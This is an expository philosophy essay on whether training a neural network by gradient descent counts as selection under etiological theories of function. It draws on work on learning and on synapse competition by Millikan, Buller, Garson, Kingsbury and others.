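# Whether training a neural network by gradient descent counts as selection in theories of function

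## Theories that explain function by history, and how gradient descent changes a network

Etiological theories of function hold that a thing's function depends on the causal history that explains why the thing exists or persists. The usual example is the heart, whose function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have continued to have hearts. Philosophers of biology have worked on such theories since the 1970s, and most of the theories require the history to include selection, which in this example means that hearts that pumped well outcompeted some alternative.

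A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the program's errors. In the trained network, researchers can sometimes identify a part with a recognizable job, such as a group of units that respond to curved edges in photographs. Training apparently left that part in place because its job reduced errors. But gradient descent changes a single network, and does not pick the best from a group of competing networks. Whether the part is for detecting curves, in the sense that a heart is for pumping, therefore depends on what selection is and whether functions require it.

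The curve detector has a function in one sense of the word, whatever its past. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a component's function is what it contributes to a more complex capacity of the system that contains it. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, argued that biology needs both this notion and the historical one, because they are used in different kinds of explanation. For example, myelin, the sheath around some brain cells, lets those cells conduct signals efficiently over long distances. A scientist may cite that effect to explain how the brain performs a complex task, or to explain why the myelin is there. The dispute about trained networks concerns explanations of why a part is there.

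The question matters most to philosophers of mind. Many of them hold that what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys these views. They are attractive because a system can fail to perform its function, which helps explain how a representation can be wrong. Someone who takes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat represents a cat, although no cat is there, and a theory of representation has to explain what makes this a mistake. If parts of a trained network have historical functions, a defender of these views can explain in the same way how a network could misrepresent an image, rather than merely give an output that its users dislike.

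### What a theory of function has to explain

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three things philosophers commonly want from a theory of function. One is that it should separate functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only breathing is its function. Likewise, a curve detector uses electricity whenever it runs, but using electricity is not its function.

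A theory of function should also account for how biologists use functions to explain why a trait exists. When Tim Caro and colleagues argued in 2014 that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they were offering a reason why zebras have stripes and not plain coats. On the etiological view, the stripes of earlier zebras deterred flies, which is part of the reason later zebras have stripes. The effect on flies came before the stripes it helps explain, so this explanation doesn't require an effect to explain its own cause.

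The remaining requirement is to allow for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, although it cannot perform it. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, gives the example of a heart too deformed to pump blood, which still has the function of pumping. Philosophers call this feature of functions "normative." Garson adds that the word here means only that a thing can have a function it cannot perform, and has nothing to do with values or ethics.

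History meets this last requirement because a thing's past stays the same when its abilities fail. Ruth Millikan therefore defined a thing's "proper function" by its history, not by its present properties or dispositions. She distinguished this project from analyzing how people use phrases such as "in order to." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that background theory in biology can make the notion of function more precise than everyday talk does. Engineers say that a unit in a network is "for" detecting curves, which would be good evidence about its function if the aim were to capture ordinary usage. On Millikan's approach it is little evidence, and the question is whether training is the same sort of process as the ones that give hearts and stripes their functions.

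### From Wright's formula to selection

Larry Wright started the modern discussion with a 1973 article. In his 1976 wording, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith attributes part of the formula's success to a change in what philosophers expected of explanations. On the model dominant in the 1960s, explaining the heart by its pumping required inferring from facts about the body that it would contain a heart, and no reasonable version of that inference works. Under Wright's looser standard, an explanation cites factors that rule out certain alternatives or make them less probable, and the context determines which alternatives matter.

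Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. Christopher Boorse argued this in 1976 with the example of a gas leak. A hose supplying chlorine to a scientist's apparatus cracks. The scientist notices, but the escaping gas knocks him unconscious before he can mend it. The crack releases gas, and it is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have repaired it. Both of Wright's conditions hold, but nobody thinks that the crack has the function of releasing gas. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, whose weight keeps the water from carrying the small one away. Wright later conceded the case of a man who grips a pole and is then unable to let go because of the current passing through him. His amended theory requires the consequence to be a "virtue," which in the case of natural selection means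 an adaptive consequence.

In each of these examples, a single thing with no rivals or copies stays where it is because of something it does. A weight in a network under training might look similar. Anyone who wants to say that trained networks have functions but the crack in the hose does not has to find a relevant difference between them. Wright's amendment is of only limited help, because it requires deciding who or what benefits from a network's low error rate.

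Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that some more recent theories also assign functions too liberally. On these theories, a part gains a function by contributing to a complex, organized system and thereby to its own persistence. He examines three ways defenders have tried to avoid this objection and argues that all three fail.

Millikan addressed this problem in 1984 by restricting functions to members of a "reproductively established family," a line of items in which later ones are copies of earlier ones. A present-day heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped and their pumping helps explain why hearts exist now. She also required that the explanation refer to selection. The crack and the small rock have no functions because they have no ancestors, while the deformed heart keeps its function because it belongs to the family of hearts. Millikan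 calls a function that an item has through its own family's history a direct proper function, as opposed to a derived one, which a new item gets from the mechanism that produced it.

Godfrey-Smith pointed out that the restriction makes it hard to account for functions acquired through learning. Fred Dretske had argued in 1988 that an animal's inner state can acquire the function of indicating some outside condition when learning recruits the state to cause a movement because of what the state indicates. Wright's formula easily covers this case, but Millikan's version does not, because it is very hard to see the inner state as the latest in a line of copies whose earlier members did the indicating. Godfrey-Smith kept the restriction anyway, since cases like the rock in the stream are harder to handle without it. Dretske's inner state closely resembles a unit in a trained network, so most of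 the problem with networks is already present in his example.

Karen Neander's 1991 definition is narrower. An organism's part has the function of doing whatever parts of that type did to contribute to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including genes shared with relatives), if this also caused natural selection to favor the genotype behind the part. Taken literally, the definition excludes neural networks because they have no genotype. This exclusion shows little, since Neander framed the definition specifically for physiology, and Kingsbury treats it as a starting point that must be generalized before it can apply to learning.

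Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, noticed that writers in this tradition had been conflating two theories. What he calls the strong theory requires that a trait's earlier instances contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing some effect, and that there was selection for the trait over alternatives because of that contribution. The weak theory requires only that earlier instances contributed to fitness in this way and so helped to bring about later instances of the trait, whether or not there was selection for it. Millikan's wording had varied between the two. In 1989 she described a function as something ancestors of the trait did that helped account for the spread of the genes behind it, but in 1993 she insisted on selection over other traits.

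Selection requires that there be variation, that the variants face the same environment, and that the bearers of one variant do better because of what that variant does. Buller illustrates the second condition with two people lifting chairs. If one of them fails because his chair is bolted to the floor, the result is no evidence of who is stronger. Suppose an inherited trait helps make sperm and eggs, and by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative to it. The trait has no function under the strong theory, because it was never selected over an alternative, but it does have one under the weak theory. Buller thinks such traits exist. Field studies have found selection on many traits of bodily form but on strikingly few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, most probably because physiological and biochemical traits vary much less. He prefers the weak theory. That theory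 has an obvious appeal for a single network with no rivals, but it still requires inheritance, which a single network does not obviously have either.

Both of Buller's theories require a contribution to the whole organism because of cases like the segregation distorter gene in fruit flies. In males with one copy, the gene disrupts the production of sperm that carry the other version, so it is in 95 to 99 percent of the male's working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. Disrupting sperm production explains why the gene survives, but biologists do not call this its function. Godfrey-Smith proposed counting only effects that help the larger system, and Buller adopts this proposal. For a network, reducing error on the training data would presumably have to stand in for fitness.

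Even a beneficial trait has effects that are not its function. Polar bears with warm coats also have heavy coats, so warmth and heaviness are associated with exactly the same average success in surviving and breeding. Only warmth caused that success, so only warmth is the coat's function. Buller argues that comparing the bears' success rates can never reveal this, and that one has to know how the coat contributed to their success.

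Theories that explain function by history must also specify which period of history matters. Emus descend from birds whose forelimbs evolved for flight, but an emu's vestigial wings do not have the function of flight. Godfrey-Smith therefore ties a trait's function to recent selection, which explains why the trait has lasted. The trait may have first arisen for a different reason. Networks often go through several stages of training with different goals, so the stage that first produced a part may not be the one that kept it.

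Two later theories loosen the requirements further. Garson's generalized selected effects theory does not require copying. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to leave more copies than others in its population, or to last longer than they did. Nicholas Shea's theory does not require selection. It allows functions to arise through stabilization, in which a feature persists because of its effects, whether through selection, learning from feedback, or contributing to an organism's survival.

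### What counts as selection

Most of these theories appeal to selection, so a definition of selection that does not mention genes is useful here. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, wanted one that would cover evolution, the immune system's reaction to foreign substances, and operant learning, in which an animal comes to repeat what brings a reward. They also wanted it to be narrow enough to mean something, and admitted that achieving both is far from easy. They define selection as "repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction" in which the interaction makes the replication differential. Items make copies of themselves, the copies differ, and the differences affect how each item fares in its surroundings and therefore how many copies it makes. When a virus enters the body, for instance, it causes some antibody-producing cells to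 multiply more than others.

Kingsbury adopts this definition, except that she requires only some inheritance from one generation to the next, rather than the very faithful copying that "replication" suggests. She also requires the cycle to repeat, and her example of a process that doesn't has become standard. Waves on a beach grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so after a while mostly hard rocks remain. This is sorting, in which items survive a test at different rates but leave no descendants, and nobody supposes that a rock's hardness is for withstanding the waves. Kingsbury would allow that the hardness of a present-day rock had a function if rocks reproduced, hard rocks tended to have hard offspring, and lasting longer gave them more offspring.

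Gradient descent is certainly repetitive and affected by the data it runs on. It is much less clear whether it involves replication or variation, for reasons that lie in the arithmetic.

### How gradient descent works

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit receives numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total after a fixed adjustment, such as replacing any negative total with zero. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. A weight of zero cuts the connection, and a negative weight makes one unit suppress the other. Large language models have billions of weights or more. Training normally begins with random weights, which produce useless outputs.

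To improve them, the training program needs a measure of how bad they are. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data, and lower is better. For each weight one can then ask how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up very slightly. This rate is a slope, like the steepness of a hillside in one direction, and the gradient is the list of all the slopes, one for each weight. Where the slope is positive, raising the weight would make the errors worse, so the program lowers it. Where the slope is negative, the program raises it. The whole rule fits on one line:

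new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Here "gradient" means the slope for the weight in question, and the step size is a small number that the engineers choose.

Suppose a network has a single weight and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2, the correct output is 6, and the weight starts at 1, so the output is 2, which is too low by 4. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (output − correct output) × input, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. The slope is now −9.6, so the next step raises the weight to 2.28 and lowers the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as the weight approaches 3. At 3, the output is correct and the slope is zero, so the weight doesn't change.

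The same rule updates all the weights in a larger network at once. Suppose the little network had a second weight, on an input that was 0 in this example. No small change to that weight would alter the output, so its slope would be zero and it would not move. How far a weight moves depends on how much a small change to it would change the loss, given the current values of all the other weights. Each step uses a small batch of examples drawn at random from the data, so a weight that does not move on one batch may move on the next.

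Two features of this procedure cause most of the philosophical trouble. First, a slope describes what would happen to the loss if a weight were slightly different, but the program never builds that slightly different network to test it. It calculates every slope from the current network, in a single backward pass through the layers called backpropagation. Second, each new value overwrites the old one. We can describe the weight of 1.8 as a successor to the weight of 1, somewhat as a daughter cell succeeds its parent, or as the same weight with a new value, as when a person's height changes. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the theories of Millikan and Buller require descendants, and a single weight that changes value does not produce any.

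The loss measures different things in different kinds of training. In next-word pretraining, the data are ordinary text, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, such as the label "dog" for a photograph, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from it. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

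### Five questions about any training process

These differences matter, because a process may meet one theorist's conditions for selection and fail another's. Five questions bring the conditions out.

1. What varies? The candidates include whole networks, parts of one network, single weights, and the outputs that a network produces. A process could be selection among outputs without being selection among weights.

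2. Do the rivals actually exist? Buller's strong theory requires real variants in a common environment. A weight setting that appears only in the calculation of a slope was never in any environment.

3. Does one item's success cause another's loss? Hard rocks do not outlast soft ones at the soft ones' expense. On Garson's theory functions arise only within a population, a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or of leaving copies.

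4. Does anything make copies? Millikan, Neander and Buller all need a line of descent, and so do Hull, Langman and Glenn.

5. Does the effect explain the persistence? Every etiological theory needs a yes here, including Wright's, which needs little else. A part of a network may reduce the loss and have lasted for some other reason, or it may have several effects that always occur together, like the warmth and the weight of a polar bear's coat, only one of which made any difference to the training.

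## Learning by trial and error in animals: whether behaviors are copied

Operant conditioning, or learning from rewards, changes one animal's brain within its lifetime, much as gradient descent changes one network. Several philosophers who tie functions to selection count this kind of learning as selection. If they are right, selection does not require a group of competing organisms. But most of them also hold that selection requires copying, and it isn't obvious that a pigeon's pecks are copies of its earlier pecks.

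### The pigeon and the button

Kingsbury's example in *Learning and Selection* is a pigeon in a box with several objects, including a button that releases food when pecked. At first the pigeon does various things, such as scratching the floor, and occasionally pecks the button by chance. Over time it pecks the button more and does the other things less. If the food stops coming, it pecks the button less often again, which psychologists call extinction.

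This appears to fit the definition in *A general account of selection*. The pigeon's behaviors vary, the box responds to them differently, and the difference affects how often each one recurs. Unlike the alternatives in gradient descent, the unrewarded behaviors, such as scratching the floor, actually occur. The behaviors also compete, at least in the sense that a pigeon is not scratching while it pecks.

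The pigeon keeps pecking the button because pecking brings food. An effect of earlier pecks therefore explains the present ones, which for Garson is the most important reason to think that the behavior has a function. The example also meets the other two requirements on a theory of function. Pecking makes a tapping noise, but that is not its function, because the noise did not make the pecking frequent. And if the feeder jams, the next peck fails to perform its function. Evolution did not favor pecking at this button in particular, since no ancestral pigeon met a button that released food.

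Millikan says that her definition of proper function covers learned behaviors as well as organs and instincts. Because the definition requires ancestors, she has to show that learning involves copying. According to Garson, her 1984 book treats one instance of a behavior as a copy of an earlier one, much as one stretch of DNA is a copy of another.

### Papineau's child and the word "blue"

The philosopher David Papineau needed learning to explain beliefs as well as behavior. In his 1987 book *Reality and Representation*, he argued that what a belief represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on selection. Natural selection could explain why people who hear a dog growl nearby form a belief that makes them ready to flee, but it cannot directly explain beliefs about protons, which nobody had until recently. Millikan holds that such beliefs derive their functions from the mechanisms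 that produce them. Papineau holds instead that learning is itself a selection process, so learned beliefs have functions of their own.

His one example, as Kingsbury reports it, is a child learning to say "blue." When a belief leads the child to say something like "blue" while pointing at a blue thing, the adults around him approve. His tendency to form that belief in front of blue things becomes fixed, and his tendency to form beliefs that make him say "red" in front of them disappears.

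This resembles the pigeon example, but Kingsbury doubts that children learn this way. The belief that adults reward would have to be about what the word means, not that the object is blue, because infants can tell colors apart at four months, long before they do anything adults could approve or correct. The theory that children learn words by conditioning has been out of favor since Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of the psychologist B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. Parents often praise the right word, but children learn to talk without praise. So Papineau's example fails, but this is no evidence against the pigeon example.

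In *Naturalistic representation*, a review of Papineau's book, Devitt (1991) raises a problem for any account on which a desire gets its function, and therefore its object, because satisfying it was rewarding in the past. Many people who want to be rich and famous never will be, yet their desire is already a desire for wealth and fame. Similarly, a belief can apparently have a definite content before beliefs of its type have had any chance to be selected. Devitt also questions whether every product of a useful mechanism needs a function of its own, since hair plausibly has a function but each particular hair hardly does.

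These objections do not apply to the pigeon, whose pecking has already brought food many times. But they limit what reward can explain, because reward can give a function only to something that has already had the rewarded effect.

### What makes one thing a copy of another

If selection requires descent, a peck has to be a descendant of earlier pecks. To make that claim testable, Kingsbury proposes three conditions that B must meet to be a copy or descendant of A:

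1. B resembles A in at least some respects.
2. B exists because of A.
3. At least some of the resemblance depends on A, so that B would have lacked those features if A had lacked them.

She presents these three conditions as necessary for copying but not sufficient, because some things that are not copies also meet them. For example, the food in a person's stomach last week gave them the energy to get the food that is there now, but the new food is not a copy of the old.

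Kingsbury then constructs a case of human learning that looks as much like selection as possible. A gardener spends five years finding out how to grow good tomatoes. She begins with two hypotheses: that variety A will thrive in her soil as it is, and that variety B will. B does worse, so she drops the hypothesis about B. A does better, but not well enough, so she tries A in more acidic soil in one part of the garden and in less acidic soil in another. The plants do better in the more acidic soil and worse in the less acidic soil. She then modifies her hypothesis about the more acidic soil to include added nutrients. The new method succeeds in several trials, and she comes to believe that it works.

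Here the hypotheses seem to form a family tree. The last one is a modified version of the hypothesis about raising the acidity, which was a modified version of the first hypothesis about variety A. Each hypothesis led the gardener to do something different, and the tomatoes' response determined which hypotheses had successors. Kingsbury points out that one has to arrange the example carefully to get this result. A sensible gardener might suspect that variety B would do well in treated soil despite its poor start, and then the failed hypothesis would have successors too.

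The last hypothesis still causes a problem for Kingsbury's definition, which counts only reproduction. A hypothesis reproduces by giving rise to modified versions, and the gardener doesn't modify the last one, because it works. The best hypothesis therefore leaves no descendants. The problem remains even if selection only has to produce the belief and not maintain it. Before it became a belief, the hypothesis had to pass several trials of the kind its predecessors failed, and during those trials it survived without reproducing.

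### Pecks, hearts and common causes

The gardener's plantings, and the occasions on which she recalls the method, keep recurring after the rival hypotheses have gone, but that may not mean they reproduce. This year's planting does not seem to cause next year's, because a lasting belief causes both. Kingsbury compares red blood cells, which are not descendants of earlier red blood cells just because the same bone marrow made them all. The same objection applies to the pigeon's pecks if some inner state of the pigeon produces them.

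Kingsbury replies, crediting the philosopher Kim Sterelny, that hearts are related in the same indirect way. A mother's heart does not directly cause her child's heart, and one could describe the two as having a common cause. If that ruled out descent, hearts would have no ancestors, and the theory would lose its standard example of a function. Until someone gives a more exact account of descent, Kingsbury therefore allows that learning by trial and error may sometimes be selection.

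A mother's and child's hearts both depend on genes, and the child's genes are copied from the mother's, whereas a pigeon's pecks all come from one disposition in its brain, which reward strengthens. If hearts count as a lineage because of the copying that underlies them, the comparison gives less support to treating pecks as a lineage, since no equivalent copying underlies the pecks.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, give an example that also counts against treating pecks as copies. A woman enjoys her first child so much that she has a second. The second child exists partly because of the first but is not a copy of it. Garson and Papineau use the example to argue that new synapses, the junctions between brain cells, are not copies of older ones. Pecks are similar, because a rewarded peck brings about later pecks indirectly, by changing the animal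 that produces them.

Still, the pigeon comes closer to copying than the mother does. The second child does not take its features from the first, whereas the pigeon keeps pecking because pecking brought the food. If the box had rewarded scratching, the pigeon would have come to scratch instead. The later pecks therefore meet Kingsbury's third condition in a fairly natural sense. Since her conditions are only necessary, this leaves open whether the pecks are copies, and more facts about pigeons probably wouldn't settle it.

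### Retaining a disposition

Garson suggests a way around the question of whether behaviors are copied: learning by trial and error may be better described as the retention of one behavioral disposition over another. The pigeon starts with dispositions to peck, to scratch and so on, and reward makes one of them last while the others fade. The inner state that Kingsbury worried about is then what learning selects, rather than a common cause of the things selected. The gardener's last hypothesis is no longer a problem either, because it outlasted its rivals, and on Garson's theory that can be enough for a function.

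The suggestion works only if functions do not require copying. Garson and Papineau defend that claim against Kingsbury and say that the restriction to things that reproduce is arbitrary. They argue that a theory of function can do without the copying clause in her definition of selection, but they do not show that conditioning meets that definition. The clause excluded the rocks on the beach, so anyone who drops it needs another way to exclude them.

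Baum, in *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process*, also drops the requirement of copying but keeps behaviors as the things selected. He treats copying as only one way for things to recur, and says selection occurs when variants recur at different rates because they affect the environment differently. Pecking qualifies whether or not any peck is copied from another. But Baum's proposal is about what selection is, so a philosopher like Millikan could accept it and still say that functions require ancestors.

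### Whether learning or evolution supplies the function

Even if conditioning is selection, the functions of learned behaviors might all come from evolution. Carolyn Price argued for this in 2001 on the grounds that animals can learn the wrong thing. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, presents her argument with two mice. One mouse eats aconite, a poisonous plant, gets sick, and avoids aconite afterwards. The other eats blackberries on a day when acid rain has fallen on them, gets sick, and avoids blackberries afterwards, although they are the most nutritious fruit in its diet. Both mice learned in the same way, but only the second made a mistake, so the standard that makes it a mistake must come from outside the learning process. Price concludes that learning only develops functions that natural selection has already supplied.

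Artiga accepts this for food aversions. Mice inherit a mechanism that follows the rule of avoiding anything that smells like food that made them sick. Evolution favored the mechanism because the rule usually kept mice away from poison, so evolution set both the rule and its purpose. The second mouse followed the rule, but the result did not serve that purpose.

Artiga thinks operant conditioning is different. A rat in a box learns to press a lever when a light is on, because pressing it then brings food. No inherited rule is specific to levers or lights, or even to food, since other rewards would have worked as well. The only inherited rule broad enough to cover the case is "do whatever gets reinforced," and Artiga argues that following this rule is the same thing as acquiring a new function. The rat can still learn the wrong thing, because evolution favored the learning mechanism as a whole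 for increasing fitness, and a rewarded habit can fail to do that.

Artiga's argument is a good answer to Price because it shows how an animal could get new functions from learning and still learn the wrong thing. It gives weaker support to the claim that learning alone supplies the function. The rule about food is also open-ended, since it applies to foods no ancestor ever ate. Price could say that rats inherit the function of doing whatever brings rewards, and that pressing this lever is just how this rat performs it. The argument also does not help with the worry about common causes, because it treats a repeated action as a replicated one without explaining how one action copies another.

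Garson and Papineau propose addiction as a case in which learning and evolution would supply different functions. When an animal gets an unexpected reward, its brain releases dopamine, a chemical signal that seems to strengthen the connections responsible for the behavior that led to the reward. Alcohol, nicotine and cocaine cause a large release of dopamine without any biological reward. An addict's drug-seeking therefore becomes established because it leads to dopamine. They find it natural to say that this behavior has the function of getting the drug. That function could not come from the evolved function of conditioning, which is to establish behaviors that bring biological rewards.

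Someone who agrees with Price can reject that intuition by saying that the drug has made the learning mechanism malfunction, and that drug-seeking has a cause but no function. Garson and Papineau wonder whether the issue is worth disputing, since learning and evolution assign the same function in all the familiar cases.

### Learning without alternatives

Much human learning involves no trial and error. Kingsbury describes someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France. The reader remembers the fact and forgets the typeface, the color of the print and perhaps the book. She discards these details, not a rival belief such as that Paris is the capital of Spain. She may never have considered the question before. She also gets no obvious reward. Kingsbury allows that people might be built to enjoy acquiring well-supported beliefs, but that pleasure would not make the process a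 form of selection, because there was nothing to select from.

Dropping the copying requirement does not help here, because Garson's theory still requires one item to outlast others, and the reader's belief had no competitors. Garson accepts that animals can learn by imitating others without anything like selection, and Artiga agrees that much learning is not selection. Artiga mentions Price's example of a lion cub that learns to hunt by watching older lions, well before it could succeed or fail at a hunt of its own.

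Papineau might instead claim that selection produces concepts, and that beliefs have functions because they consist of concepts. Kingsbury replies that a whole does not get a function from its parts in this way. Suppose that parts of several discarded machines fall together by accident and form a device that can open cans. The handle is for turning a cog and the blade is for cutting, but the device as a whole isn't for anything.

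Kingsbury also doubts that selection produces concepts. According to some cognitive scientists, infants start with a large stock of possible concepts, and experience preserves some while the rest disappear. She objects that nothing multiplies in this process. Garson's theory could avoid that objection if the possible concepts compete with one another, but the point about the can opener would still apply.

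She concludes that operant conditioning may well be selection, that some other trial-and-error learning may be too, and that learning from reliable testimony is definitely not. Papineau therefore cannot appeal to learning in general to explain how beliefs get their functions. In one respect, training a network on labeled photographs is more like reading about Paris than pecking at buttons. Each photograph comes with the correct answer, so the network does not have to hit on it by chance before training can favor it.

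## Synapses that compete for one target: selection without copying

Synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals, form, grow stronger or weaker, and sometimes disappear, but they do not reproduce. In early development, some synapses seem to drive others out, and Garson built his theory of function largely around these cases. If a synapse can get a function just by outlasting a rival, a part of a neural network could have a function without having ancestors, although it might still need rivals.

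### Closing one eye and closing both

In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied how the brain's visual cortex depends on early experience by sewing kittens' eyelids shut over one eye, which let light through but hid the shapes of things. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) reports that after three months the kittens were blind in the closed eye, and most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. Normally about 80 percent of these cells respond to both eyes, according to Garson (2012) in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*.

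A closed eye's connections fail mainly when the other eye's connections are active and can take over the same cells. If the connections withered from disuse alone, closing both eyes should leave cells that respond to neither, but when Hubel and Wiesel closed both, the cells still responded readily to both eyes. In monkeys, the researchers could see the takeover. Signals from the two eyes normally reach the cortex in alternating bands about half a millimeter wide, and after one eye had been shut, the open eye's bands spread into the closed eye's territory.

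Disuse also does some harm. When monkeys had both eyes shut for many months, a considerable fraction of their cells responded sluggishly or not at all. Even a short closure of both eyes left monkeys, unlike kittens, with few cells that responded to both eyes. Wiesel's explanation is that a cell keeps its connections from both eyes only if the eyes are active together.

An experiment by R. W. Guillery separates the two explanations more cleanly. He closed one eye of a kitten and destroyed a small patch of the retina in the open eye. Then he measured cells in the relay station between the eyes and the cortex, which shrink when they lose connections. In the region that both eyes serve, most of the closed eye's relay cells had shrunk, but those corresponding to the destroyed patch were normal in size. All of these cells had been equally idle, but only those with active competitors from the open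 eye had shrunk.

Zhou, Lai and Gan (2017), in *Monocular deprivation induces dendritic spine elimination in the developing mouse visual cortex*, found the same pattern in individual connections. They photographed spines, the small knobs on a nerve cell's branches where it receives many of its synapses, in living four-week-old mice. Over three days, mice with one eye closed lost 19.1 percent of their spines, compared with 11.0 percent in untreated mice. Mice with both eyes closed lost 10.4 percent, about the same as untreated mice. Closing one eye also made no significant difference in a part of the cortex that receives signals from that eye alone. These results show that the extra loss depends on an imbalance between the eyes, but they don't show one synapse displacing another, because the images don't show which eye had been driving each lost spine.

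### Muscle fibers that keep one nerve cell

Such a displacement is easier to observe where nerves meet muscles. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells contact each muscle fiber, but two weeks later only one does. The regularity of this outcome suggests that the nerve cells compete until one remains, but *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* (Robinson 2012) lists two other explanations that biologists had proposed. The extra contacts might disappear at random, or the nerve cell and the muscle might determine in advance which contact will stay.

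Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*, tested these explanations in week-old mice. They looked for muscle fibers that still had two axons, the long extensions through which nerve cells send signals. Usually the axon that covers less of the contact area withdraws within days. They used a laser to destroy the axon that covered more, then checked the other one the next day. If the remaining axon's withdrawal had been settled in advance, it should have kept withdrawing.

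The weaker axon loses its place because the stronger one is there. In the 14 cases where the researchers removed the stronger axon, the weaker one had started with an average of 12 percent of the contact area, and sometimes only 1 percent. A day later it was still there in every case, and in nearly all of them it had spread over the whole area. At 18 other fibers, the weaker axon had already detached when the researchers destroyed the stronger one, and in 10 of those it grew back toward the muscle and reoccupied at least some of the site. The sample is small because 87 further attempts failed for technical reasons, but the weaker axon survived so consistently in the first group that chance is a very poor explanation.

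### Garson's parity argument

On Garson's generalized selected effects theory, a trait's function is whatever effect made it leave more copies than its rivals (differential reproduction) or outlast them (differential retention). Hearts and zebra stripes get their functions through differential reproduction. The function of a synapse that survives in the kitten's cortex is whatever effect made it outlast the others.

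Garson argues that the reasons for thinking that natural selection gives things functions apply equally to retention over rivals, so anyone who accepts the first source of functions should accept the second. His argument does not rest on a close resemblance between this process and evolution. The main reasons are the three requirements on a theory of function. If a neuroscientist asks why a cell in the kitten's cortex has synapses only from the open eye's pathway, a correct answer is that those synapses carry visual information, and this effect explains why they are there. The theory also separates functions from accidents, since a surviving synapse has many effects that played no part in its survival. And a synapse that later stops working, as some do in Alzheimer's disease, keeps the history that gave it its function.

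The argument applies only to people who accept some selected effects theory, and Garson grants that it would also fail if there were an independent reason to prefer the older version. For instance, someone might hold that when biologists speak of a trait's function, they just mean that it evolved by natural selection. Garson replies that many defenders of the older theory base their case on one or more of the three requirements, and that philosophers disagree about what biologists mean.

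Millikan can also give synapses functions by saying that the brain's mechanism for adjusting them evolved to fit an animal to its surroundings, and that each new arrangement of synapses takes a derived proper function from that mechanism. Her example is a chameleon that turns a color no chameleon has ever been. The new pattern has no ancestors, but the skin mechanism evolved to provide camouflage, so the pattern is for camouflage. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks they are unnecessary here. He also points out that it can be hard to tell which mechanism the function comes from. For example, a brain area that responds to written words in the reader's own language might derive its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, one for communicating, or one for tracking regularities in general. The difficulty of identifying the area's function doesn't show that it lacks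 a derived one.

A more serious problem is that the parity argument is hard to limit to selection. Tim Lewens argued in 2004 that the considerations in favor of selection also apply to sorting, as when waves grind up the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones. The remaining rocks are still there because they are hard, while their color made no difference and so would count as an accident. A rock that later cracks would still have its history. Lewens concluded that looking for a principled line between real functions and "as-if" functions is a waste of time. Garson wants to keep that line, but he needs more than the three requirements to draw it.

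### Rocks, crystals and ball bearings

For Kingsbury, the rocks have no functions because they leave no descendants. Her copying requirement excludes synapses as well.

The older theory also assigns functions to things that have none. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can meet all the usual conditions for natural selection, including something like inheritance. Yet a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine in which smooth ball bearings are more likely than rough ones to fall into certain gaps, where the machine duplicates them. Eventually most of the bearings are smooth. Smoothness has spread by copying, but it has no function. The older theory therefore needs a further condition too.

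Garson instead requires a population whose members affect one another's chances. He says that rocks scattered on a beach don't meet this requirement, and neither do the crystals or the ball bearings. Two axons on one muscle fiber do affect each other, as the laser experiment showed.

Karen Neander suggested a harder case to him. Suppose the rocks lie in a pile, and when waves hit the pile, the hard rocks grind down the soft ones. The rocks now affect one another's chances of lasting.

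Garson's first answer used linkage, a measure he took from John Matthewson. Linkage is the share of possible pairs in a group whose two members affect each other's success. He imagines ten rocks stacked in a flat pyramid, in rows of four, three, two and one, where each rock affects only the rocks it touches. Six pairs of rocks sit side by side, and each of the six rocks above the bottom row rests on two others, which adds twelve pairs. That makes 18 of the 45 possible pairs, so the linkage is 0.4. When several axons compete for one muscle fiber, the success of any one means the failure of all the rest. With three axons, all three possible pairs are in conflict, so the linkage is 1.

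Garson suggests that a population might need a linkage well above 0.5, though he admits the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. The measure depends heavily on the size of the pile. Removing the pyramid's bottom row leaves six rocks with 9 of 15 possible connections, a linkage of 0.6. Removing the next row too leaves three rocks that all touch, so the linkage is 1, the same as for the axons. The remaining rocks grind one another exactly as before, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mark any difference in what they do.

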